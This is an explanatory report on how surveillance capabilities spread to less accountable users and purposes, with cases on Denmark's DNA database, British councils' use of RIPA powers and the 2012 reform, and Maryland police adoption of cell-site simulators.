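# Downward migration of AI capabilities: how tools authorised for serious uses spread to less accountable users

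## What is downward migration, and who counts as a less accountable user?

Downward migration is the spread of a capability from closely supervised users and serious purposes to less supervised users, minor purposes, or both. For example, the small city of Ridgeland, Mississippi, installed licence plate readers, which are camera systems that recognise passing vehicles and record the time and place of each sighting. Its police chief told the press at the time that they helped solve cases from "theft to crimes of violence". In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, analysed police search logs and found that Ridgeland officers had also searched the camera network over noise complaints and for background checks on job applicants.

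A capability moves down when new users get it or when existing users apply it to less serious matters. Either can happen without the other, so a grid shows the possibilities better than a line. Most of the examples come from Denmark's police DNA database.

| | Serious purpose | Lesser purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Original users** | Danish police search DNA profiles in murder and rape cases | Danish police search the same database to catch burglars |
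| **New users** | A murder inquiry in Norway draws on the Danish database | School police in the US state of Georgia search plate cameras to check where pupils live |

Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, trace how Denmark's DNA database came to be used to investigate burglaries. Parliament had approved it for a short list of crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. When it opened in 2000, police could not register people charged with burglary, but a gap in the law let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm wanted to tackle a wave of break-ins. Burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind, and a new laboratory technique could draw a profile from the saliva on them, whereas the old one had needed visible blood or semen.

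The Bornholm officers collected the litter and had the DNA profiles from it stored as unknowns. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the database without registering it. An early match tied one burglar to four stored profiles, and the burglar eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most other districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. In 2005, parliament changed the law so that police could also register burglars and most other people charged with imprisonable offences.

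The move to foreign users went less smoothly. Danish police were already exchanging profiles with other European forces by 2004, but an EU plan to link all the national databases by August 2011 was held up by incompatible software, profiles that only partly overlapped, and governments that lacked the majority to pass the necessary laws. Denmark's database was still not fully connected when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote.

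### Function creep, and the complaint inside the term

Function creep is an older and broader term than downward migration. It means the gradual expansion of a system beyond the purposes that justified its introduction, whoever uses it. Scholars used the term for years without examining it. Koops (2021) examined it in *The concept of function creep* and defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

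In this definition, a system's proper activity is roughly what people understand it to be for. A change is transformative when it turns the system into a different kind of thing, and imperceptible when it happens in steps that each look like more of the same. It is contestable because people who might have objected to the whole change never saw it as a whole.

Innovation also gives systems new functions, often more abruptly, but it isn't usually called function creep. For Koops, the difference is acknowledgement. Function creep worries people partly because of the change itself and partly because nobody has properly recognised it as a change that needs discussing. Koops notes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and something uncanny. A critic who uses the term is therefore arguing that an apparently small extension is really a change in kind and should be publicly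 debated. A supporter of the new use can agree with the critic on all the facts and still reject the label.

Bornholm fits the definition fairly well. Storing one more unidentified profile was routine, but after four years the database was dominated by a crime that had never come up in six years of political debate. Parliament's 2005 vote also moved the database further toward less serious crimes, but it fits the definition badly because it was an explicit decision. Downward migration covers both events, which is one reason for using a second term.

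Function creep can also run upwards, from a less serious purpose to a more serious one. The EU built its Eurodac fingerprint database to stop people from filing asylum claims in several countries at once, and a later proposal gave police access to it for fighting crime.

Other writers define the concept differently. Bøge and Lauritsen drop the criticism implied by the term and use creep as a neutral name for technologies changing as they spread. Kornweitz argues in *function creep*, an essay on algorithmic systems, that creep is how these systems normally operate, because developers build them to be multifunctional. That seems right about much software but much less right about the Danish database, where lawmakers had written a list of crimes that anyone could compare with later practice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "drift" for a change that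 the concept misses, in which a system keeps its official role but the way it performs that role shifts steadily in one direction. A purpose limit (any rule, contract term or technical control that allows a tool or data to be used only for stated ends) would not catch drift, because the official purpose stays the same.

### Five questions about accountability

A Norwegian detective on a murder case is not obviously less supervised than a Danish one, so the Norwegian cell of the grid may contain only sideways movement. Deciding whether any of it is downward requires a way to compare supervision.

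*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European government, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough by itself, because no forum has to examine it. Formal punishment is not essential. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums, and many of them obtain redress without the power to sanction anyone.

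For a surveillance tool, this comes down to five questions about any given use:

1. Who approves it?
2. Is there a record of it?
3. Who reviews the record?
4. Can the person affected find out?
5. What follows a breach?

Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, so the question about approval is an addition. Covert tools need it. People who never learn of a search cannot complain about it, and prior authorisation, meaning approval of a particular use before it happens, may be the only point at which an outsider looks at the case. Recording and reviewing need separate questions because an audit log, the record of who used a system, when and why, can sit unread. One police officer in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly gave "la la la la" as the reason for a plate search and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).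 (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader. The institute is a public-interest law firm and is suing Norfolk over its cameras, so it has a side.)

These questions give mixed results for a British intelligence service and an elected British council. In some respects the intelligence service is no less accountable than the council, and in others it is no better supervised, even though it is a national body.

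An intelligence service and a local council can both carry out directed surveillance, which means covertly watching particular people for an investigation. An intelligence service can approve this through its own designated officers. A council in England or Wales also needs a magistrate's approval, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, published by the independent body that oversees covert powers. That requirement was introduced after councils were criticised for using surveillance against such things as dog fouling. The intelligence service can also use far more intrusive methods that are closed to councils, such as intercepting calls, which requires a minister's warrant and a judge's approval.

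Both keep records. East Devon District Council, for example, tells staff in *Granting authorisations for directed surveillance* to keep each authorisation and the magistrate's order on a central register. IPCO reviews both bodies, though it reviews each council only every three years, according to IPCO's *Local authorities*. Its inspectors also check whether councils are using covert powers inadvertently, a likely mistake for organisations that seldom use them.

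Neither the council nor the intelligence services have a general duty to tell people that they watched them. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance by either can complain to a special tribunal, which can award compensation. It is easier to find out about the council's surveillance, because freedom of information law applies to the council but not to the intelligence services. The council is also easier to punish, because voters can remove the councillors and the council has to defend its evidence if it takes its target to court.

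For directed surveillance, the council has stricter approval and more open politics, but its inspections are sparse. The approval requirement seems to deter councils from using covert powers, and IPCO has described its effect as "chilling". But local government is not inherently accountable. In its 2017 report, IPCO complained that councils in Northern Ireland were using surveillance powers with no external scrutiny, at a time when IPCO was overseeing the intelligence agencies.

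How accountable a user is depends on the particular tool and how it is used, and the organisation's rank tells us little. Accountability can vary even within one police department. EFF's main objection to licence-plate cameras is that officers can search their data without a judge's approval, which they would need to get location data from a phone company.

### Widening, breach and abuse

News reports often run together three kinds of event that have different causes and different remedies.

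Lawful widening means that a new user or purpose falls within the rules. This can happen because a legislature has changed the rules, as Denmark's did in 2005, or because they never excluded the new use, which is how Bornholm's officers could pursue burglars five years earlier. Both were legal, but the 2005 change had the democratic authority of a vote, which the earlier use lacked.

Use in breach of the rules is use for official work that goes beyond what law or policy allows. The Institute for Justice reports that in Henrico County, Virginia, fire marshals had access to the plate camera system although state law prohibits it. The county discovered this in an internal review and ended their access. In Alexandria, also in Virginia, audit reports and emails revealed at least 56 apparent misuses, mostly searches without the case number or adequate explanation that department policy requires.

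Personal abuse occurs when an official uses the tool for private ends. The institute's examples include a police chief in Georgia who tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times.

The institute's database listed 279 incidents by early December 2026, all classed as "abuse", including cases in which a camera misread a plate and police stopped an innocent driver. The database is a valuable catalogue of harm but is close to useless as a measure of downward migration, because a police chief who stalks a former partner has not given the tool a new accepted purpose. School residency searches, which officials defend in public, are a much better example of migration, and no one has admitted or proved any misconduct in them.

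Breaches and lawful widening of use need different remedies. A police force can sack or prosecute the stalker, and it can catch many breaches with tighter access controls and regular audits. Reversing a lawful widening requires changing the rules, and the people who would have to change them may well think the new use is a good idea.

### Purpose limitation

European data protection law has a principle aimed at this problem, called purpose limitation. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, divides it into two parts in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013): organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes, and they must not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

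The first requirement is purpose specification, which means an organisation must have settled on a specific, openly stated and legitimate purpose by the time it collects the data. Phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" are usually too vague.

Compatible use then governs later uses of the data. Some new purposes are allowed, and the Working Party accepts that this has value, since data an organisation already holds may be useful for something nobody foresaw. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the old one, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards the organisation has put in place. For example, an electricity network that searches household smart meter readings for signs of tampering is probably making a compatible use of them, given proper safeguards,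 but police who search the same readings for indoor cannabis farms are not.

The Working Party imagines a case it calls borderline, in which a council's housing department wants to search tenants' grant claims for signs of illegally divided houses that lack fire precautions. Grants and fire safety are separate matters, and tenants would not expect the search, but it might make them safer. The Working Party suggests warning the tenants first and giving them time to act.

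The principle has two gaps as an answer to downward migration. It applies to personal data, so it does not determine which agencies may buy a device. A legislature can also override it. The Working Party thought that police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints was incompatible with the reason for collecting them, but conceded that a law meeting strict conditions might still permit such access.

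People also disagree about whether the principle suits AI. Licence plate readers and facial recognition are AI, since both depend on software that recognises patterns in images. Large language models are also AI, as is risk scoring, which ranks people or places by the likelihood of future crime. AI does not include DNA databases, councils' covert cameras or cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. These older tools matter mainly because they have longer histories.

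Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, concluded that purpose limitation is still useful for profiling, personalisation and automated decisions. Critics of the principle argue that data-driven systems get their value from reusing data for unplanned purposes. The obstacles Biega and Finck found were more practical: too little concrete guidance, weak enforcement, and the difficulty of removing personal data from a model after training.

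For a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and has no single built-in use, the first difficulty is establishing what it was originally for. The Danish database had a list of crimes that anyone can look up. The nearest equivalent for a language model that drafts letters, writes code and summarises police files is whatever the developer's terms or the customer's contract specifies.

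## What happened when British councils used covert surveillance powers?

The British Parliament set much looser limits in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) than Denmark's parliament did for its DNA database, which it tied to a short list of crimes. An official could authorise directed surveillance in the interests of national security, but also to detect any crime, however minor, prevent disorder, protect public health or collect taxes. The official had to believe that the surveillance was necessary for one of these purposes and proportionate to its aim.

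Following someone takes no special equipment. What RIPA offered was legal cover, because surveillance that stays within a valid authorisation is lawful.

### Was RIPA an anti-terror law?

In January 2011, a Home Office review of security powers stated that RIPA had never been solely about terrorism and that councils had no role in counter-terrorism. Critics still often describe RIPA as an anti-terror law that councils used against dog owners. In 2012, Eric Pickles, the minister for local government, wrote of councils using "powers intended for terrorism or serious criminal investigations" on trivial matters.

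The dates support the Home Office. As passed by Parliament, the Act's first schedule included "any local authority" among the bodies that could use directed surveillance and covert human intelligence sources (people who form a relationship with someone to obtain information secretly). The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Prescription of Offices, Ranks and Positions) Order 2000 then listed the officials who could approve their use from September 2000. These included MI5 officers, the Chief Egg Marketing Inspector and, in a council, the officer managing the investigation.

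Two further orders took effect on 5 January 2004. One, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Directed Surveillance and Covert Human Intelligence Sources) Order, restricted councils to a single ground, crime or disorder, so from then on they could not invoke national security. It also gave surveillance powers to more bodies, such as the Charity Commission and the schools inspectorate.

The second, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) Order 2003, let councils obtain communications data, meaning records of calls and messages but not their content. Councils could get billing records and subscribers' names, but not data showing a phone's location. The government had withdrawn an earlier draft after critics called it a "Snoopers' Charter". The replacement covered fewer agencies but still included councils, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

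Access to communications data did migrate downward. The original Act gave it to the police and intelligence services, and Parliament later voted to extend it to councils. But the effect on accountability was mixed, because some public bodies could already obtain such data under other laws with fewer safeguards.

Councils were among the first users of directed surveillance under RIPA, so the power did not migrate to them. But much of the public had not realised this. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, noted in *A Democratic Licence to Operate* that the extent of councils' access surprised some people. Koops suggests that a system's proper activity is what people understand it to be for. By that standard, councils' use of RIPA looked like function creep, even though the law had allowed it from the start.

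### Eleven a day, or nine a year

Most of the early figures come from freedom of information requests. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, asked councils how often they had used RIPA and published the answers in 2010. Its main finding, according to Statewatch's *The Grim RIPA*, was that 372 councils had carried out 8,575 surveillance operations in two years, or more than eleven a day. A second survey found 9,607 operations at 345 councils between 2008 and 2011, or more than eight a day, according to HuffPost UK's *Councils Abusing Anti-Terror Laws To Catch.. Dog Owners And Smokers?*

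The first survey works out at between eleven and twelve operations a year per council, and the second at about nine. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, defended them by citing a similar average. It said that the average council used the powers fewer than ten times a year, and that the powers helped to catch rogue traders, loan sharks and benefit cheats.

Eight operations a day across all councils and nine a year per council are the same finding expressed in two ways, and neither figure shows how many operations were trivial. Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers* lists 26 councils that had used RIPA against dog fouling and seven that had used it to enforce the smoking ban. These are counts of councils, so they don't give the share of operations. Fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of waste, accounted for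 550 uses, or about 6% of the total. One of the best-known examples, Suffolk's test purchase of a puppy, used a standard method of checking on traders, in which an official poses as a customer.

Councils also varied widely around the average. Kent, the heaviest user in the second survey, reported 315 operations in three years. Kirklees used directed surveillance four times in 2010, for anti-social behaviour and noise.

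These surveys are only a rough guide to the national total. Their periods overlap, so adding them would count some operations twice. They also differ from an earlier Liberal Democrat count. Inner Temple Library's *Extent of council spying revealed* (2009) gives that count as 10,000 uses over five years in England and Wales, or 2,000 a year, while Big Brother Watch's first survey, which also covered Scotland, implies nearly 4,300 a year. Use may have risen, or the two may have counted different things.

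Councils became notorious partly because they were more willing than other users of the powers to answer questions about them. Big Brother Watch also wrote to 235 other public authorities, and only 13 confirmed that they had carried out RIPA investigations. Several national bodies, including Royal Mail and the schools inspectorate, refused to say. The BBC admitted using the powers to catch people without a television licence but would not give details.

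The LGA also defended councils by saying that they made only 0.3% of requests for communications data. Official figures for 2013 show the same share. Public authorities made 514,608 requests that year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities making little use of communications data powers*. The police made 87.7% of them, the intelligence agencies 11.5% and councils 0.3%, or roughly 1,500. Only 132 councils made any requests, and 121 had never used the power.

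Councils' use of the powers attracted years of headlines but made up only 0.3% of the total, so anyone who judged the system by its most memorable cases would have badly misjudged who was using it. But that figure does not cover directed surveillance, such as following people in the street, which is more intrusive. Police forces authorised about 20,000 of these operations a year in the late 2000s, and the second Big Brother Watch survey implies that councils authorised about 3,200 a year. Councils' share was therefore probably above 10%.

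### The Poole case

In 2008, Poole Borough Council secretly watched a family for three weeks to find out where they lived. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010) describes the operation in detail.

Jenny Paton and her partner owned two properties in the town, one inside the catchment area of an oversubscribed school and one outside it. Paton gave the address inside the area when she applied for a place for one of their children. Two callers told the council that the family didn't live there, and the second alleged that Paton had boasted about the deception. Paton's driving licence and car insurance showed the address she had given, but school records listed one of the other children there and another at the property outside the area. Offer letters were due within weeks. On 8 February, the day of the second call, the head of children's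 services applied for permission to watch the family, and the council's head of legal services granted it.

The application named both parents and all three children, who were between 3 and 10 years old. It cited crime and disorder and also national security, a ground councils had been barred from using since 2004. Most likely, nobody had deleted that printed option from the standard Home Office form.

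An education officer drove past both properties every day, sometimes watched from a parked car, and once followed Paton and the children along ten roads to a school. The officer saw the family's car at the first property only once and concluded that they lived at the second. But eligibility depended on where the family had lived on 11 January, a month before the surveillance began. The council eventually decided that they had probably been living in the catchment area on that date and offered the child a place.

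At a meeting in March, officials told the parents about the surveillance, and the family complained to the tribunal the following year. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal's July 2010 decision was the first it had published on a council's use of RIPA surveillance.

The council argued that it was investigating a possible fraud. The tribunal found that its real purpose was to check the address and withhold the school place if the address was false. The council had no record of prosecuting parents for this, or even of threatening to, and its forms warned only that a child could lose the place. The tribunal also found that officials had not considered other ways of checking, or whether they needed to watch the children, who were not suspected of anything.

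The tribunal's decision on proportionality was narrower than its reputation suggests. It found the surveillance disproportionate because the council had targeted three young children. It did not accept that the surveillance was disproportionate merely because officials could have visited or interviewed the parents first, since the council had already asked for documents and still had reason for doubt. The family, who had not asked for money, won a declaration that the authorisation was invalid and a finding that the council had breached each member's right to private life.

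The tribunal left open whether another council could show that a false address amounted to fraud, so similar surveillance could continue elsewhere, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) pointed out. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that Poole apologised and said it would no longer use RIPA to investigate school applications. The council's cabinet had already stopped using surveillance in school admissions on the advice of a committee of councillors.

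Poole's surveillance broke the rules, but a council watching for dog fouling could well have been within them, because dog fouling was an offence and before 2012 the law set no minimum level of seriousness. Poole's aim was arguably more serious, since a family that lies about its address takes a school place from another child, and the tribunal heard evidence that many saw this as a growing problem.

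### The 2012 reform

The coalition government that took office in May 2010 had promised to restrict councils' use of RIPA even before the Poole ruling. In its review, the Home Office considered two ways to set a seriousness threshold, a rule that allows a tool only for offences above a set level of seriousness. It rejected a list of permitted offences because the list could run to hundreds of entries and would need constant updating. It preferred a test based on the maximum prison sentence for the offence.

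The review considered three thresholds for the maximum sentence an offence must carry before councils could use surveillance: six months, one year and three years. A three-year threshold would have matched the one for intercepting calls, but it would have ended most council surveillance apart from the worst cases of benefit fraud and waste dumping. A six-month threshold would still allow many trading standards investigations. All three would rule out offences punishable only by a fine, which included dog fouling and selling alcohol or tobacco to children. The review recommended six months, with an exception for underage sales. Hasan, in *Restraining RIPA*, credits that exception to lobbying by the LGA.

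Parliament adopted this scheme in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. From November 2012, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval for directed surveillance, covert sources and communications data. The threshold applied only to directed surveillance. The review had excluded the other two so that councils could still use them against rogue traders who prey on vulnerable people, because some of these traders' offences carry no prison sentence.

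East Devon District Council's *Directed surveillance and covert human intelligence sources policy* sets out the threshold. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, even if the suspect is unlikely to go to prison. This rule is easy to apply but is a crude measure of how serious a case is. It might not have stopped the surveillance in Poole, since fraud carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Review by a magistrate would have been a better safeguard there, if the magistrate had asked why three small children were listed on the form.

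Hasan, a solicitor who runs a training company, thought many councils would see the reform as a political gesture. Most councils used the powers only a few times a year, and critics of the threshold argued that the minor offences it excluded were the ones residents complained about most. The reform also singled councils out. In *House of Lords, Second Reading, Monday 27 June 2016* (2016), a briefing on new surveillance legislation, the Local Government Association said councils faced stricter oversight than any other body with access to communications data.

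### How much did the reform change?

In December 2016, the Liberal Democrats published another survey, which found 2,800 operations by 186 councils over five years, according to IBTimes UK. That is about three a year per council, a third of the rate in the second Big Brother Watch survey, although the surveys covered different sets of councils and the five years began before the reform.

Headlines focused on another number from the survey, more than 50,000 days of surveillance. An authorisation can remain in force for many more days than officers spend watching. Poole council formally cancelled its authorisation after almost ten weeks, although the officer had stopped watching after three weeks.

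The Independent's *Councils use Ripa spying powers to perform covert surveillance on the public* highlighted Allerdale council's use of RIPA against people feeding pigeons and Midlothian council's monitoring of a barking dog. Neither case shows that the reform failed, because the Allerdale case may have come before the reform, and Midlothian is in Scotland, where the reform did not apply.

Council surveillance has fallen, according to official counts, the most recent of which are in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Police use is a helpful comparison because the police faced neither the magistrate requirement nor the six-month threshold.

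| Directed surveillance authorisations per year | Councils | Police and other law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | about 3,200 (2008–2011 survey) | about 20,000 (around 2007) |
| 2017 (estimated from nine months) | 310 | 5,989 |
| 2019 | 327 | 5,388 |
| 2024 | 206 | 5,154 |

By 2017, council use had fallen by about 90% and police use by about 70%. If council use had fallen by the same proportion as police use, it would have been around 1,000 a year in 2017. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the fall would have happened without the reform. The police figures start earlier, and the council survey may include some operations that IPCO counts separately.

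Part of the remaining gap probably arose because central government took over most benefit fraud investigations from councils between 2014 and 2016. These investigations had been one of the main reasons councils used RIPA. In the 2016 survey, surveillance of benefit claimants accounted for tens of thousands of the days authorised, at least a third of the total. Losing this work would have cut council surveillance substantially whatever the approval rules were. In its 2017 report, IPCO suggested further causes alongside the change in the law, including tighter budgets and closer work with local police.

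The reform explains even less of the later drop. Councils' authorisations halved to 156 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and have only partly recovered. Meanwhile, their use of communications data roughly doubled, from 212 authorisations in 2020 to 418 in 2024, though the 2024 figure was still only about 0.1% of the national total.

The reform had a clearer effect on what councils could investigate than on how often they used surveillance. In England and Wales, a council can no longer get authorisation to secretly watch people over dog fouling. It is uncertain how many other operations the reform prevented, because the published totals don't separate benefit fraud from other work year by year. By 2017, IPCO was concerned that councils and other bodies might be using surveillance too little, and that the public might one day ask why they were failing to investigate crimes.

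## How did a military phone tracker reach town police departments?

Police forces in Maryland acquired cell-site simulators much more quietly than British councils got their covert powers, which came from a published Act of Parliament. In March 2014, a state senator asked at a hearing whether the state police owned a simulator, and a sergeant replied that the information was classified. The state police had signed a secrecy agreement with the FBI two years earlier.

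That exchange comes from a 2016 investigation by Capital News Service, a newsroom at the University of Maryland's journalism school. Its reporters obtained purchase orders, secrecy agreements and usage logs from police forces across the state.

### How the device works

A mobile phone constantly scans for masts with a good signal and identifies itself to the one it connects to. A cell-site simulator imitates a mast with a strong signal, so nearby phones connect to it and send it their identifying numbers. Police can use the simulator to find a phone whose number they already know. They can also learn which phone a suspect is carrying by collecting the numbers of all the phones around the suspect, often in several places, and looking for the one that recurs.

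Both methods collect data from bystanders' phones, because the device has to receive other phones' numbers before it can identify the target phone. The Department of Justice acknowledged this in a 2015 policy, which also warned that phones in the area might briefly lose service. The policy barred the department's own agents from using the devices to collect calls, texts or anything stored on a phone.

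In May 2014, for example, Baltimore detectives were looking for Kerron Andrews, who faced attempted murder charges over the shooting of three people. As Judge Leahy recounts in *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews* (2016), the phone company Sprint sent police GPS coordinates accurate only to within 200 to 1,600 metres. These led them to a group of 30 to 35 flats.

A detective then brought a simulator called Hailstorm, a successor to the StingRay, and entered the phone's serial number. The display showed the phone's direction as an hour on a clock face, with a reading for how close it was. This led officers to one flat, where they found Andrews on the couch with the phone in a trouser pocket. The detective agreed in court that the device had sent a signal through the wall of the home.

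### From the battlefield to Annapolis

According to Capital News Service, the simulator was developed for foreign battlefields, and intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement first used it overseas. As the technology improved, it spread through federal agencies at home, including the Secret Service, the immigration service and the tax authority. The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) counted 310 devices at the Department of Justice and 124 at the Department of Homeland Security. The two departments had spent more than $95 million on the technology in five years.

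Local forces learned of the devices from federal agencies and sometimes got them from those agencies too. In *New Justice Department Policy Requires Warrants for Cell-Site Simulators* (2015), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says documents it obtained revealed that the FBI was supplying the technology to other police agencies.

The military and local police were using simulators during the same period. A former Marine told Capital News Service about operating them in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008. Baltimore's police were already using one by then, and Montgomery County got its equipment at about the same time. Local police did not have to wait for army surplus because Harris Corporation, a commercial manufacturer, was willing to sell to them.

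Federal grants helped local police pay for the trackers. Annapolis, a small state capital, bought its device with a Justice Department grant of about $185,000 in 2010. The city police's summary listed finding violent offenders among the programme's purposes, but also tracking "persons of interest" and monitoring crowds. The sheriff's office in Prince George's County received $327,000 from the Justice Department. Within a month of installing its system, the office had caught four suspects in cases that included a carjacking and three attempted murders.

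Harford County is the clearest example of counter-terrorism money paying for drug policing. In 2011, its sheriff, Jesse Bane, approved buying more than $400,000 of surveillance equipment with a Homeland Security grant meant to prepare high-risk urban areas for terrorism and other threats. Bane later said the aim had been to stop drugs coming into the county, and estimated that officers used the simulator about once a month. This may not have breached the grant's terms, since "other threats" could cover a great deal.

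Grants helped police buy the devices but were not essential. According to FedScoop, the House committee found that police in Baltimore and the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation had bought devices with Homeland Security grants, while police in Washington, D.C., and Alexandria, Virginia, had used local money. Some forces evidently wanted the device enough to pay for it themselves, and each further search cost little once they had it.

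### The FBI's secrecy agreements

Buyers also had to sign non-disclosure agreements with the FBI and Harris as a condition of sale, according to *Criminal Procedure* (2019), a Maryland Department of Legislative Services briefing on a bill to regulate simulators.

Baltimore's police and prosecutors signed a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI in 2011. It barred them from revealing anything about the phone tracker in warrant applications, in evidence to the defence or in testimony without the FBI's written approval. If a court ordered disclosure, they had to alert the FBI so that it could intervene. If the FBI asked, prosecutors had to seek dismissal of the case rather than describe the device.

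The FBI argued that disclosure would teach criminals and terrorists how to evade the equipment. That is a reasonable argument for protecting technical details, but a weak one for hiding the method from the judge who has to approve it. In the Andrews case, detectives applied for a "pen register" order, which traditionally lets police collect the numbers a phone calls and receives. Their application mentioned a "cellular tracking device" but did not explain that police would make the phone reveal its position inside a home. A judge signed the order before the search, but without enough information to assess what police planned to do.

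Secrecy also weakened prosecutions. In 2014, a Baltimore judge excluded a stolen phone from evidence after a sergeant declined to explain how officers had traced it, citing "Homeland Security issues". In Prince George's County, a public defender asked whether federal marshals had used a simulator to find a client, and prosecutors responded by offering a plea deal. The client, who had faced up to 25 years, got seven.

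An FBI spokesman told Capital News Service that the bureau did not tell local police how they could use their devices. So although the FBI could have a prosecution dropped to enforce the agreements' strict disclosure rules, it did not use this power to limit the devices to cases of terrorism or violent crime. Techdirt's *The FBI Is Still Pretending Stingrays Are Super Secret Cop Spy Tech* (2023) criticised the bureau for still trying to keep the devices out of court, years after their existence became public.

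### What police used them for

The forces kept very different records, which makes direct comparison difficult. These are the main figures that Capital News Service gathered.

| Force | Period | Recorded use | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore City | 2007 to early 2015 | 4,300 | No published breakdown by crime |
| Howard County | 2011 to 2016 | 129 | At least 27 arrests; 41 drug cases produced one |
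| Maryland State Police | 2012 to 2016 | 125 | Most often in Baltimore County and Wicomico County |
| Baltimore County | 2014 and 2015 | 191 targets | Police located 173 |
| Montgomery County | April 2015 to March 2016 | 80 | 24 for homicide, 3 for kidnapping |
| Annapolis | late 2011 to 2016 | 17 | Police located 7 targets |

Baltimore's total is far larger than the others. It became public in April 2015, when a detective testified about it. Heath investigated the city's cases for USA Today and found that detectives had used the simulator to look for someone who smashed a car window and took a phone, a car thief, and a woman who made harassing phone calls.

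In Howard County, drug cases were the largest category and led to a single arrest. Police ran several of these searches to identify phones for later wiretaps, so an immediate arrest was not always the aim.

In the best-known Maryland case, a delivery worker in Annapolis reported being robbed of 15 chicken wings and three sandwiches, worth $56.77 in all. Police got a court order, used the simulator and failed to find their target. The case was more serious than the price of the food suggests, because robbery involves force or the threat of it. A threshold based on the maximum sentence, like the one Britain set for councils in 2012, would not have ruled out the search. Baltimore's search for the woman who made harassing calls is better evidence that the device was being used for minor offences.

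Montgomery County's police said they used their simulator for violent felonies and never for minor or property crimes. Of the 80 uses, 27 were for homicides and kidnappings. The other 53 may all have been for violent felonies too, but the county did not release a breakdown that would confirm this. Even so, the contrast with Baltimore suggests that police leaders could choose how far to let use spread.

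None of the logs contained an explicit reference to national security. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in 2016 that she knew of no case in which local police had uncovered terrorism with a cell-site simulator.

Simulators are clearly useful to town police for work unrelated to terrorism, such as finding missing children and wanted suspects. The Washington Times (2016) reported testimony that state police had used one to help find a 14-year-old runaway, who was at the home of a 28-year-old sex offender. Baltimore County located about nine in ten of the people or phones it looked for. The objection is to police using simulators in secret, for any offence they liked, with no rule about what happened to bystanders' data.

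### Warrants, but no list of crimes

Maryland began requiring police to show probable cause for real-time phone tracking in October 2014. Probable cause means a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence or a wanted person. The older pen register orders had required only that the information be relevant to an investigation.

In September 2015, the Department of Justice told its agencies to get a warrant before using a cell-site simulator, except in emergencies and in rare cases where the law did not require one and getting one was impracticable. Agents looking for a known phone had to delete all data as soon as they located the phone, and at least once a day. When trying to identify an unknown phone, they had up to 30 days to delete the data. The Department of Homeland Security adopted similar rules.

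These policies covered federal agents, including when they helped local police, but not local police using their own equipment. They were also internal rules, and the Justice Department's policy, by its own terms, gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. For a time, then, many local forces worked under looser rules than the federal agencies that had the devices before them. The House committee found in 2016 that many state and local forces still relied on the weaker relevance standard. It recommended making federal grants for simulators conditional on following the federal rules.

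In March 2016, Maryland's second-highest court ruled in the Andrews appeal that using a simulator was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Local police therefore needed a warrant, or an order that met the same standard, unless a recognised exception applied. The court upheld the exclusion of a gun found in the flat. It also criticised the secrecy agreement for keeping judges from getting the information they needed to decide whether a search was reasonable. Prosecutors then dropped the charges and Andrews sued the police, according to Campbell Law Observer's *Cell Site Simulators Meet the Fourth Amendment*.

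Some lawyers disagreed with the ruling. A commentator in the Federalist Society's *Cell-Site Simulators and the 4th Amendment* argued that using the device is not a search and that the Constitution requires no warrant.

Maryland's highest court, the Court of Appeals, soon limited the ruling's effect in *State v. Copes* (2017). Police had used a simulator to find a murder victim's missing phone, also under a pen register order. Judge McDonald, writing for the majority, held that even if the order fell short of a warrant, the officers had reasonably relied on it, so prosecutors could use the evidence. Three of the seven judges dissented.

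The Maryland General Assembly acted in 2020, after several earlier bills had failed. Its *Criminal Procedure* (2020) requires a court order based on probable cause, with an exception of up to 48 hours for emergencies. It limits how long police can keep bystanders' data and bars its use as evidence. Police must tell the phone's user about the search within ten days of the order expiring, though a judge can delay this. Each force also had to publish how many times it used the tracker each year.

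The law did not limit simulators to serious crimes. A judge can approve one for any "misdemeanor or felony", so the harassing calls and the stolen chicken wings could both still qualify. The courts and the legislature had dealt with most of the accountability problem but had barely addressed which purposes justify using a simulator.

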